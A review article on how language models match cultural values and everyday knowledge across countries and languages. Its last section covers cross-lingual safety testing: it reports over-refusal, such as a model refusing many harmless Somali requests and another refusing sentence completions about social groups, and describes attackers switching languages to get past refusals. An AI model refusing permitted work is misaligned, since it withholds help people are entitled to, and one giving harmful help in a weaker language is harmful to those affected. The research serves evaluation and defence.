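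The Inglehart–Welzel map uses a country's answers to these questions to place it on two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being". For all the models except GPT-3, they also used similar wordings and averaged the results. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models all leaned towards self-expression but varied more on the traditional–secular axis.

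The team then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, and did this for 107 countries and territories:

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
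| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country reduced the average distance by more than a third in the three newest models. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. It started so close to Finland that almost any change would have made the match worse. Its distance from Taiwan also grew, from 2.40 to 3.94, which this doesn't explain.

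Later papers sometimes misreport this result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) says that the models resembled Western countries whatever cultural context the prompt specified, but correctly gives the 71–81% improvement a few sentences later. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that reviews such studies, reports the result correctly.

### Comparing the spread of answers

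An average can hide disagreement, because a country split evenly between 1 and 10 has the same average as one split evenly between 5 and 6. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), therefore compares the full spread of answers. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. For each question, the team compared the share of people in a country who chose each answer with the probability that a model gave it.

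The similarity score is 1 minus a measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance:

similarity = 1 − √(H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2)

P is the model's spread of answers, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread. For a question with two answers, chosen by shares p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split. The similarity score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

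One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, so its H is 0.103. If these are the only two answers, the scores are:

| Country | Chose a strong economy | H of the country | Average with the model | H of the average | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.978 | 21.3% | 0.747 | 0.55 |
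| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.999 | 25.0% | 0.811 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.656 | 42.2% | 0.982 | 0.22 |

For the United States, 0.747 − (0.103 + 0.978) / 2 is about 0.206. The square root is 0.454, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.55.

Like most Americans, the model chose democracy, but its score is fairly low because it almost never chose the economy, while four in ten Americans did. The score also doesn't account for the order of the answers, so a model that answers "agree" when people answer "strongly agree" scores no better than one that answers "strongly disagree". Many later studies use the Wasserstein distance, which counts a bigger difference between answers as a bigger mismatch.

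Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking how someone from Russia would respond moved its answers towards Russian ones, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about Russians. Durmus and colleagues suggest the model may have learned only superficial associations between countries and values.

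### Does the language of the question matter?

When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers didn't become most similar to those of Russians, Chinese people or Turks. Changing the language might have had this effect because a model's training text in each language comes from different writers. People who speak two languages also sometimes answer a survey differently depending on which one the interviewer uses.

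Newer studies have produced conflicting results on whether asking a model questions in a given language brings its answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on ten countries and eight languages. Using the country's own language instead of English brought the answers closer to public opinion there in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. Changing the language moved Gemini's answers slightly closer to the speakers' opinions and the other three models' answers slightly further away.

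Liu and colleagues showed the models five examples and had them estimate what percentage would choose each answer, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer, which is closer to what a user would see. The 82% also counts improvements of any size. With no country named, GPT-5's match with China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the questions were in Chinese, but its match with Germany fell from 0.883 to 0.880 when they were in German. Asking in the local language seems to help a little in some setups, but it does not reliably produce local opinions.

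*Clash of Languages* (2026) found something similar for politics. The position that models treat as neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, but the study detected no link between these shifts and the values people report in surveys. It covered 16 languages, which is too few to rule out a link.

The language of a prompt can also affect the advice a model gives. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression to be more severe when they read about it in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same difference between people.

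*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and concluded that better language skills don't necessarily bring a better cultural match. Many languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, are also shared by countries whose people disagree about a lot.

### Naming a country or an occupation

Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three ways of mentioning a country. The table shows how much closer each model's answers came to those of the country's people. The gap started between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number in the table means the gap grew.

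| Model | Language only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How would someone from Egypt answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

(Egypt is one of the countries they used.)

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but even GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap. The models improved most on religion and had more trouble with trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi predicted local answers less well than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did.

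Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found a similar pattern with a different questionnaire, based on Geert Hofstede's theory of cultural dimensions. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By default, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States, and naming a country moved seven of the eight closer to that country. The models had trouble matching China and Japan, although two came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

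In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer the ten map questions as people in 234 occupations. The models' answers were more secular for accountants and security analysts and leaned more towards self-expression for designers and counsellors, but most occupations stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map. The study compared these answers with data for countries rather than for real workers in each occupation, so it shows what models associate with a job but not whether those associations are accurate.

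### Can further training reduce the mismatch?

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether further training brings models' answers closer to those of real survey respondents, using small open-weight models from the United States, Poland and China. They described 63 groups of people by country, sex, age and education, and compared each model's answers with the real ones. They then trained the models on fewer than 1,200 examples from the five groups with the worst match. The training took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

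This training reduced the mismatch of Bielik, the Polish model, by 16.8%, and all five groups benefited. But the worst-matched groups changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. Correcting a model for one group can evidently make it worse for another, so a developer would need to check all the other groups too.

Survey answers may also be poor training material. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) cites research by Adilazuarda and colleagues in which training on World Values Survey data made models portray cultures as more alike and damaged the models' factual knowledge.

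### Do models have stable values to measure?

All of this assumes that a model's opinions stay roughly the same from one test to the next. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that this assumption often fails. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. The models' responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

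Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The original test had made the model choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

Libovický found that the results also depend on how researchers collect the answers. He tested four small open-weight models and measured the average squared difference between their answers and people's. On this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. A Mistral model differed from the United States by 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and picked its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do. When it always picked the most probable word, the difference was 0.188. The same model's answers could therefore resemble those of a Western country or of no country in the study, depending on the method.

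Even a close match on average can be misleading, because it doesn't show whether a model's answers are correlated in the way people's opinions tend to be. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the setup that best matched American averages, the correlations between the Mistral model's answers differed more from those of Americans than any two countries' correlations differed from each other.

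In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map study with twelve models and measured how much of the result was noise. For each model and question, they compared the total variation from repeated runs and reworded prompts with the spread between models. The variation was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries.

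Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place Llama 3.1 8B on the map because it declined to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. These are among the questions on which cultures differ most, so leaving them out would distort the comparison.

There are some good replies to the objection. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their models, and all ten leaned towards self-expression despite the noise. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's scores for the countries correlated at 0.966 or higher with its original scores. This doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues, because many individual answers can change while the model stays closest to the same countries. Khan and colleagues themselves don't think such tests are fundamentally invalid.

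In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that the answers vary around a stable centre. But most models differed more from even their closest country than any two countries did from each other. On this evidence, a model whose closest match is Finland doesn't necessarily express Finnish values. Part of the case for stability rests on a test of guessing the emoji in tweets, which is a weak guide to moral opinions.

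The objection therefore applies much more strongly to precise claims than to broad ones. The lean towards self-expression has appeared across many models and question wordings, at least in English. A claim that one model is slightly closer to Swedish values than another is hardly worth making without checking how much the models' answers vary. Testing values less directly might also help. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the map questions into situations where a model must choose what to do.

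### Where do the values come from?

The values a model expresses likely come from its training text, the people who rate its answers, and the principles its developer writes down for it. Durmus and colleagues describe all three for their 2023 model. Most of its pretraining text was in English. The raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The written principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Because all three were present, a survey of the finished model can't show how much each contributed.

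**Training text.** Libovický cites a study by Kazemi and colleagues, which found that GPT-4o tended to reflect a society's values better when more digital material was available in that society's main language. Error rates were five times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. However, Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Qwen models leaned towards self-expression values even though their training included a lot of Chinese text. They take this as evidence against explaining a model's values simply by its training text. The evidence would be stronger if they had also asked the questions in Chinese.

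If the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that fit their own values, training will make such answers more likely. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by David Rozado in which chat models leaned left politically, while the same kinds of models were fairly neutral after pretraining alone. This suggests that the lean arises after pretraining, but not necessarily from the raters, because developers also apply their written principles at that stage. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

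**Written principles.** A developer that tells its model to respect individual rights and treat people equally will probably get answers that score high on self-expression, whoever rates them. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the narrow range of values they found to later training, because developers want models to be stable and controllable. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained with different principles, which would be a much better test of the principles' effect.

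The developer's home country is a poor guide to the values a model expresses. None of the three models that Czolgowski and Iyasele tested matched its home country best, and the Chinese one matched Chinese respondents worst of all. However, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found distinct cultural outlooks in ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot.

### Should a model mirror local opinion?

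Wedgwood and colleagues warn that a high alignment score, which shows that a model's answers match a survey, doesn't make the model morally right. Durmus and colleagues decline to say how closely a model should match each country.

The best argument for mirroring is that people use models to write and think. Tao and colleagues worry that someone who drafts emails with a model may express more trust in strangers or more support for gender equality than they intended. Suggestions from a model can also change the writer's views, at least for a while. If millions of people use the same few models, their opinions could become more alike without anyone having argued for the change.

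Mirroring local opinion can be a problem because some local opinions concern other people's rights. One question in the World Values Survey is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Another, in GlobalOpinionQA, is whether men make better business executives than women. If a company sorts job applications with a model that mirrors the local majority, the model could rank a woman lower in one country than in another for the same work.

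Or suppose an unmarried seventeen-year-old asks about contraception at Neema's clinic, in a district where most adults think she shouldn't have it. A model that mirrored local opinion might discourage Neema from helping, while one that followed a principle of equal access to health care would tell Neema what is safe and legal.

Defenders of mirroring can reply that somebody has to decide which rights are universal. The Universal Declaration doesn't mention abortion or sexual orientation, and people within Western countries disagree about abortion. A developer that applies "universal" principles has to interpret them, and its interpretation may closely resemble its staff's opinions. This is a good reason to be wary of vague principles, but it doesn't show that the majority in each country should decide instead.

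People within a country also disagree, so there is no single national opinion for a model to express. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, it chose free speech. In the survey, 57% of Turkish respondents wanted the government to be able to prevent such statements, and the other 43% did not choose that answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with individuals of different backgrounds in 29 European countries and Israel. Surveys can also miss what people think, especially where the state punishes dissent.

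Liu and colleagues suggest the average of all countries as a plausible target. That would stop any one country from dominating, but a worldwide majority can be as hostile to a minority as a national one.

Part of the dispute goes away if a model separates describing an opinion from acting on it. It can tell a user what most Turks think about protest without adopting their view, and most models in the Wedgwood study did best at predicting other people's answers. But describing opinions isn't enough when a model has to give advice or rank applicants. Following local custom on how to address an elder, or on whether to involve the family in a decision, usually does little harm if the person concerned agrees. The case for mirroring local values is much weaker when it would deny someone help or equal treatment, because that person may be the user.

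## What do models know about daily life in different cultures?

Recent models can usually pick the right fact about daily life in a country from a list of options, but they are much worse at producing the fact themselves, especially in a small language. When a prompt doesn't mention a country, some models have tended to default to Western food, names and festivals.

### Asking local people

Few people write down the everyday details of life in their town, so tests built from web pages miss many of them. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses questions and answers from local people instead. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team kept 500 that made sense everywhere, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and filled in the name of each country or region. Five people from each place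 then gave short answers.

A model's answer counted as correct if any of the five had given it. These are the average scores of 16 models, all now out of date, when the team asked in the local language:

| Place | Language | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1% |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8% |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2% |
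| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2% |

Language can't explain all of this. GPT-4's scores for North and South Korea were 31.6 points apart, although both sets of questions were in Korean. Human reviewers found that most of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in South Korea. Stereotypes made up 48% of its wrong answers about Ethiopia. Whatever the question about food in West Java, it kept naming *seblak*, one of the region's most famous dishes.

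Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *CulturalBench* to have harder questions, covering 45 countries and regions. Contributors described something from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned each description into a question with four options, and the contributor could revise it to make it harder for another model. Five local people checked each question, and the team kept the 1,696 on which at least four agreed. All the questions are in English, so weak Bengali doesn't lower a model's score on questions about Bangladesh.

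OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, scored 89.6%, close to the human score of 92.4%. But the options can reveal the answer. A program that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name, such as chopsticks for China, scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Chiu and colleagues therefore made a second version in which a model judges each of a question's four options true or false and has to get all four right. o1's score fell to 61.4%. This strict marking can understate how much a model knows. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time would get all four right only 61% of the time (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61), if its mistakes were independent. Models did worst when several options were correct, averaging 20.9% compared with 49.6% on questions with one right answer. They tended to choose only the best-known answer, such as chopsticks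 for eating in China, where people also use spoons.

On this harder version, average scores ranged from 57.9% for North America to 37.8% for the Middle East. South Asia was near the top at 51.5%, while South America and eastern Europe were both at 41.5%. The range is much narrower than BLEnD's, probably in part because every question was in English.

A model's country of origin did not reliably predict how well it knew the culture of its home region. Qwen1.5, from China's Alibaba, did best on questions about China in BLEnD, but in CulturalBench GPT-4o beat China's DeepSeek V3 on East Asia and France's Mistral Large on western Europe.

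### What has changed since 2025?

BLEnD has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on its answers. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and place and ran a competition in which 62 teams submitted final entries. Some entries got perfect scores on the original questions about China and nearly perfect scores on those about Ethiopia. The organisers suspect that Gemini and GPT-5 had been exposed to the original test.

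The newly written parts are therefore more informative. The table shows how GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on some of them with a simple prompt:

| Place | Multiple choice, in English | Short answers, in English | Short answers, in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 97.4% | 67.4% | 78.6% |
| Egypt | 94.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Bulgaria | 99.2% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Basque Country | 93.2% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
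| Ireland | 91.1% | 60.0% | 41.0% |
| Morocco | 84.9% | 43.4% | 31.2% |

The winning short-answer system looked up passages about each region and passed them to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5%, the same as the older GPT-4.1 on its own.

Some of the missing 40% comes from the marking, because an answer has to match the wording of one that local people gave, apart from differences such as word endings. When one team had people re-mark its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. Local people wouldn't score 100% either. In the original BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got an average of only 3.2 votes out of 5.

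*MSQA* (2026) tested newer models on questions drawn from sources in each language rather than translated. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7 out of 100, GPT-5.5 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 52.8, far below the averages above 90% that leading models get on translated exams. Gemini's scores in eleven languages ranged from 52.8 to 79.7. A newer version of a model isn't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in Portuguese (67.3 compared with 50.0) but lower in Russian (30.8 compared with 59.0).

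*MSQA* attributes the differences between languages more to how much a model has probably read about a culture than to how fluent the model is in the language. This explanation is plausible, but hard to check while most developers keep their training data private.

### Knowing a fact and retrieving it

GPT-4.1 answered questions about France better in French than in English, but it answered questions about Ireland much worse in Irish. Myung and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 models. Asking in the local language helped when that language was Spanish or Chinese, but English worked better than Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic.

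The likely reason is that knowing a fact and being able to retrieve it in a given language are separate requirements, which is the distinction behind INCLUDE-2.0's paired questions. For Ireland, GPT-4.1 produced 60% of the answers in English but only 41% in Irish, so it evidently knew many facts that it couldn't retrieve in Irish. It probably learned them from English text, since most writing about Irish life is in English. French people mostly write about their lives in French, which the model handles well, so asking in French makes the answer easier to retrieve. For Morocco, the model seems to have trouble with both knowledge and retrieval, since it scored low in English and lower in Arabic.

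The marking may exaggerate the retrieval problem, because matching words is harder in languages whose words change form a lot, such as Irish and Basque. Ecuador also seems to be an exception, since GPT-4.1 scored 53.2% in Spanish and 61.2% in English. This is more likely a quirk of GPT-4.1's answers than a problem with Spanish, because the winning system scored 69.8% in Spanish and 58.6% in English.

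If retrieval is the obstacle, translation should help, though it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. One team in the competition had models answer in English and then translated the answers. Its system beat GPT-4.1 in Irish (48.8% to 41.0%) and Basque (54.6% to 46.0%) but did far worse in Bulgarian (34.6% to 60.2%), a language GPT-4.1 already handled well. The team chose different models for different places, so these results don't isolate the effect of translation.

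### What models assume by default

BLEnD's questions name the country. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that people don't talk to chatbots this way; someone in Madrid, for example, doesn't begin a question with "in Spain". A model may know what Spaniards eat but still suggest an American breakfast to a user in Spain who doesn't name the country.

The best-known test of such defaults is CAMeL, introduced in *Having Beer after Prayer?* by Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023). They took sentences from Arabic Twitter posts, removed a name, dish, drink or similar item, and measured which words 16 models were likely to put in the gap. In 250 of the sentences, the context clearly called for something Arab. In one, for example, the writer praised her Arab cooking and said what she had made that day.

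The bias score is the share of all possible Arab–Western pairs in which the model gives the Western item a higher probability. Suppose a model gives pizza a probability of 3%, lasagne 1%, and the Arab rice dishes *kabsa* and *maqluba* 2% and 0.5%. The Western dish is more probable in three of the four pairs, so the score is 75%. In a sentence about Arab cooking, a good model should score close to 0%.

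The models scored between 40% and 65%, about the same as on sentences with no cultural clue. A score of 50% means no preference either way, so the models failed by making little use of the context, although people sometimes describe the result as models choosing Western items. Even models trained only on Arabic had this problem. Naous and colleagues found that Arabic Wikipedia, which many developers treat as high-quality text, was the most Western-leaning of six Arabic collections, while local news and tweets were the least.

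In stories that models wrote in Arabic, characters with Arab names were more often "poor", while those with Western names were more often wealthy. Many of the characters with Arab names were born into a "poor and modest family".

All these models are now out of date. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) describes a larger version of CAMeL with English translations, which lets researchers compare a model's behaviour in Arabic and English. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of cultural bias for Asian languages.

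### Writing with AI suggestions

A model's defaults can also affect what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote without them.

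The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indian participants still used the suggestions more than American participants did, and AI wrote 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans. Both groups finished faster with the suggestions, but Indians gained less speed from each one and edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts.

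To see whether the writing converged, the researchers had a program score how similar in meaning each Indian text was to each American one. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the remaining evidence points towards American style:

- Indians with AI moved closer to Americans without it by 0.22 standard deviations, while the reverse shift was 0.12.
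- A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it.
- For the emails alone, which rarely mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55% on the emails written with AI.

The content also changed. Indians writing about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those writing with AI wrote more about lights, sweets and family gatherings.

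The shift is real but small, and it is less certain than it looks because the statistical tests treat the 2,784 pairs of texts written without AI as independent, although they come from only 53 people. Texts also became more alike within each country, so some of the convergence was towards a generic style rather than an American one. There is little sign that people's preferences changed. Without AI, 12.5% of Indian participants chose Christmas as their favourite festival, compared with 13.9% with AI.

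### Pictures of people and places

Models that read images seem to recognise monuments and landscapes more easily than daily life. *PUMA* (2026), a Polish test, reports two scores for each model. On the lower of the two, Claude Fable 5 got 85 for pictures of geography and the environment, 76 for history and culture, and 62 for contemporary life. Claude Opus 4.7 got 62, 62 and 36 in the same categories.

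A model can also draw conclusions about people from their surroundings. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) tested six open-weight models on images of the same person in different settings, such as in a church or a mosque, or in richer or poorer surroundings. The models listed the person's likely moral and political values, and the researchers compared the lists with surveys of real people.

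All six models tended to link richer surroundings with respect for authority, but in the World Values Survey, poorer people put more trust in the army, the police and strong leaders. Four of the six also did worse than chance at ranking income groups by their values when the person looked Middle Eastern. Gemma 3 got the order right in 19% of comparisons for Middle Eastern people and 85% for Black people, where chance would give 50%.

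Each of these rankings covers only three income groups, and all the models saw the same images, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. The authority pattern weakened but didn't disappear when a written description replaced the image, which suggests that the models learned much of it from text.

A model that matched the surveys perfectly would still be stereotyping, because a survey average is weak evidence about the person in the picture. Gemma 4, a newer model, refused more than 90% of these requests, and Howard and colleagues think refusing could be the better response.

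Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Qadri and colleagues in which image-generating models failed to produce cultural objects correctly and repeated clichés about non-Western cultures.

### Is culture a list of facts about countries?

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that most of this research relies on too simple an idea of culture. They reviewed 57 papers and found that 36% used nationality to distinguish cultures. Many of the papers acknowledged that this hides differences within a country.

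The CulturalBench team started with more than 3,000 questions and dropped almost half because too few local people agreed on an answer. That makes the marking fairer, but it also removes many questions on which people in the same country differ.

Zhou and colleagues also doubt that researchers can learn about a culture by collecting what people write about it. For example, Americans commonly say that people in the Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". A model learns from this what people believe about Midwesterners, and people can keep believing it after the habit has died out. Habits too ordinary for anyone to mention never appear in the collected text. The criticism applies less to BLEnD, whose contributors described their own surroundings, although they still had to generalise about a whole country.

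One of the two alternatives they propose is to study how people use and dispute culture in conversation. In one of their examples, a Latina student tells another not to speak Spanish to her because her Spanish isn't good enough. The students' underlying disagreement is about who counts as Mexican, and a list of Mexican dishes would not help a model interpret it.

Their more practical proposal is localization, which means adapting a system to a particular use and audience. For a health chatbot, patients' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. A useful test for Neema's clinic would check whether the model recommends foods that local families can get and gives times by the Swahili clock, since a score for "Tanzanian culture" would not show either.

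The drawback is that every use needs a new test, which a rural clinic can't build. A country-level test is a crude substitute, but it is easy to reuse and good enough to detect a gap as large as the one between France and Morocco.

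## Do models refuse differently in different languages?

Models often refuse a request in one language and accept it in another. Small open-weight models from 2024 refuse far fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, mostly because they write nonsense in Somali. Larger closed models show no single pattern, and several give harmful answers most often in English.

### Two errors and a complication

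Training a model to answer fewer harmful requests can easily make it refuse more harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. A refusal rate on harmful requests means little by itself, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

The refusal gap (the refusal rate in English minus the rate in the other language) covers only harmful requests, and it doesn't measure whether the replies are useful. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may give a useless reply instead of refusing, so researchers who count every non-refusal as harmful help will overestimate the danger, most of all in the languages that models handle worst.

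Someone looking for harmful help can choose which language to ask in, so the language in which a model refuses harmful requests least often matters more than the average across languages. Most people whose harmless requests are refused can't switch languages so easily.

### Harmful requests in Somali

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, put 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models in English and in Somali. The requests came from two established English tests, and Dahir, a native speaker, checked the Somali versions. All four models date from 2024, and people can run them on an ordinary computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the replies into refusals, help and unclear ones. (It declined to sort 34 of the 800, so Dahir labelled those by hand.)

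| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Refusal gap | Helped, English | Helped, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 93 points | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 78 points | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 71 points | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 40 points | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Llama's refusal gap is 93 points, but it helped with only 12 more requests in Somali than in English. Qwen helped with four in each language, and Aya helped with fewer in Somali than in English. Every model except Gemma responded to most of the Somali requests with unclear replies that were in the wrong language, incoherent or off topic.

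Dahir read the 30 Somali replies that counted as help and found only nine coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma. The other replies included garbled Somali and technical text that was mostly code. Code can be useful whatever the language around it, so some of these replies may still have been dangerous.

Dahir also tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful reply to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or fewer. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. Different raters labelled the two sets, but a gap that large suggests that Aya's refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

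Gemma had the smallest refusal gap and wrote the only fluent harmful answers. As a model's Somali improves, it will write fewer unclear replies, and its safety tuning will determine how many of the previously unclear replies become refusals. The large gaps in this test therefore poorly predict how a current model with good Somali would behave.

### Is English the safest language?

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 stronger models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most ran at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses across all configurations.

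The 61 configurations gave unsafe responses between 2.3% and 28.1% of the time. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 configurations, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones, were least safe in English. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, so their refusal gap would be negative.

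The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the prompts, and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for this, Grok's rate of unsafe responses was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in each low-resource language. A second set of prompts gave a similar overall result, with 22 of 53 configurations least safe in English.

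Sixteen of the 22 configurations in the first test are of one model, Grok, so they aren't independent evidence. The result shows that a developer can't assume English is the safest language, but not that English is usually the least safe.

A plain count of unsafe responses also can't separate a weak model from a difficult language or a badly translated prompt. To do this, Zhang, Patel and colleagues fitted a formula from educational testing, which treats models like students and prompts like exam questions:

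P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ the general difficulty of the language, and τ any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and everything else is 0. The model then responds safely 88% of the time. If the language adds a difficulty of 1, the figure falls to 73%.

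The τ term identifies individual prompts that behave oddly in one language. Native speakers found that some of the worst cases were severe mistranslations, but overall translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. The same model's responses also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so a test that runs each prompt only once is least reliable in those languages.

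### Sentences about social groups

Over-refusal can depend on language too. For *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish the same 4,900 sentences in English and Swahili. Each sentence combined one of 50 openings, such as "A … is known for", with the name of a social group. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the sentences in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. Both models now have successors.

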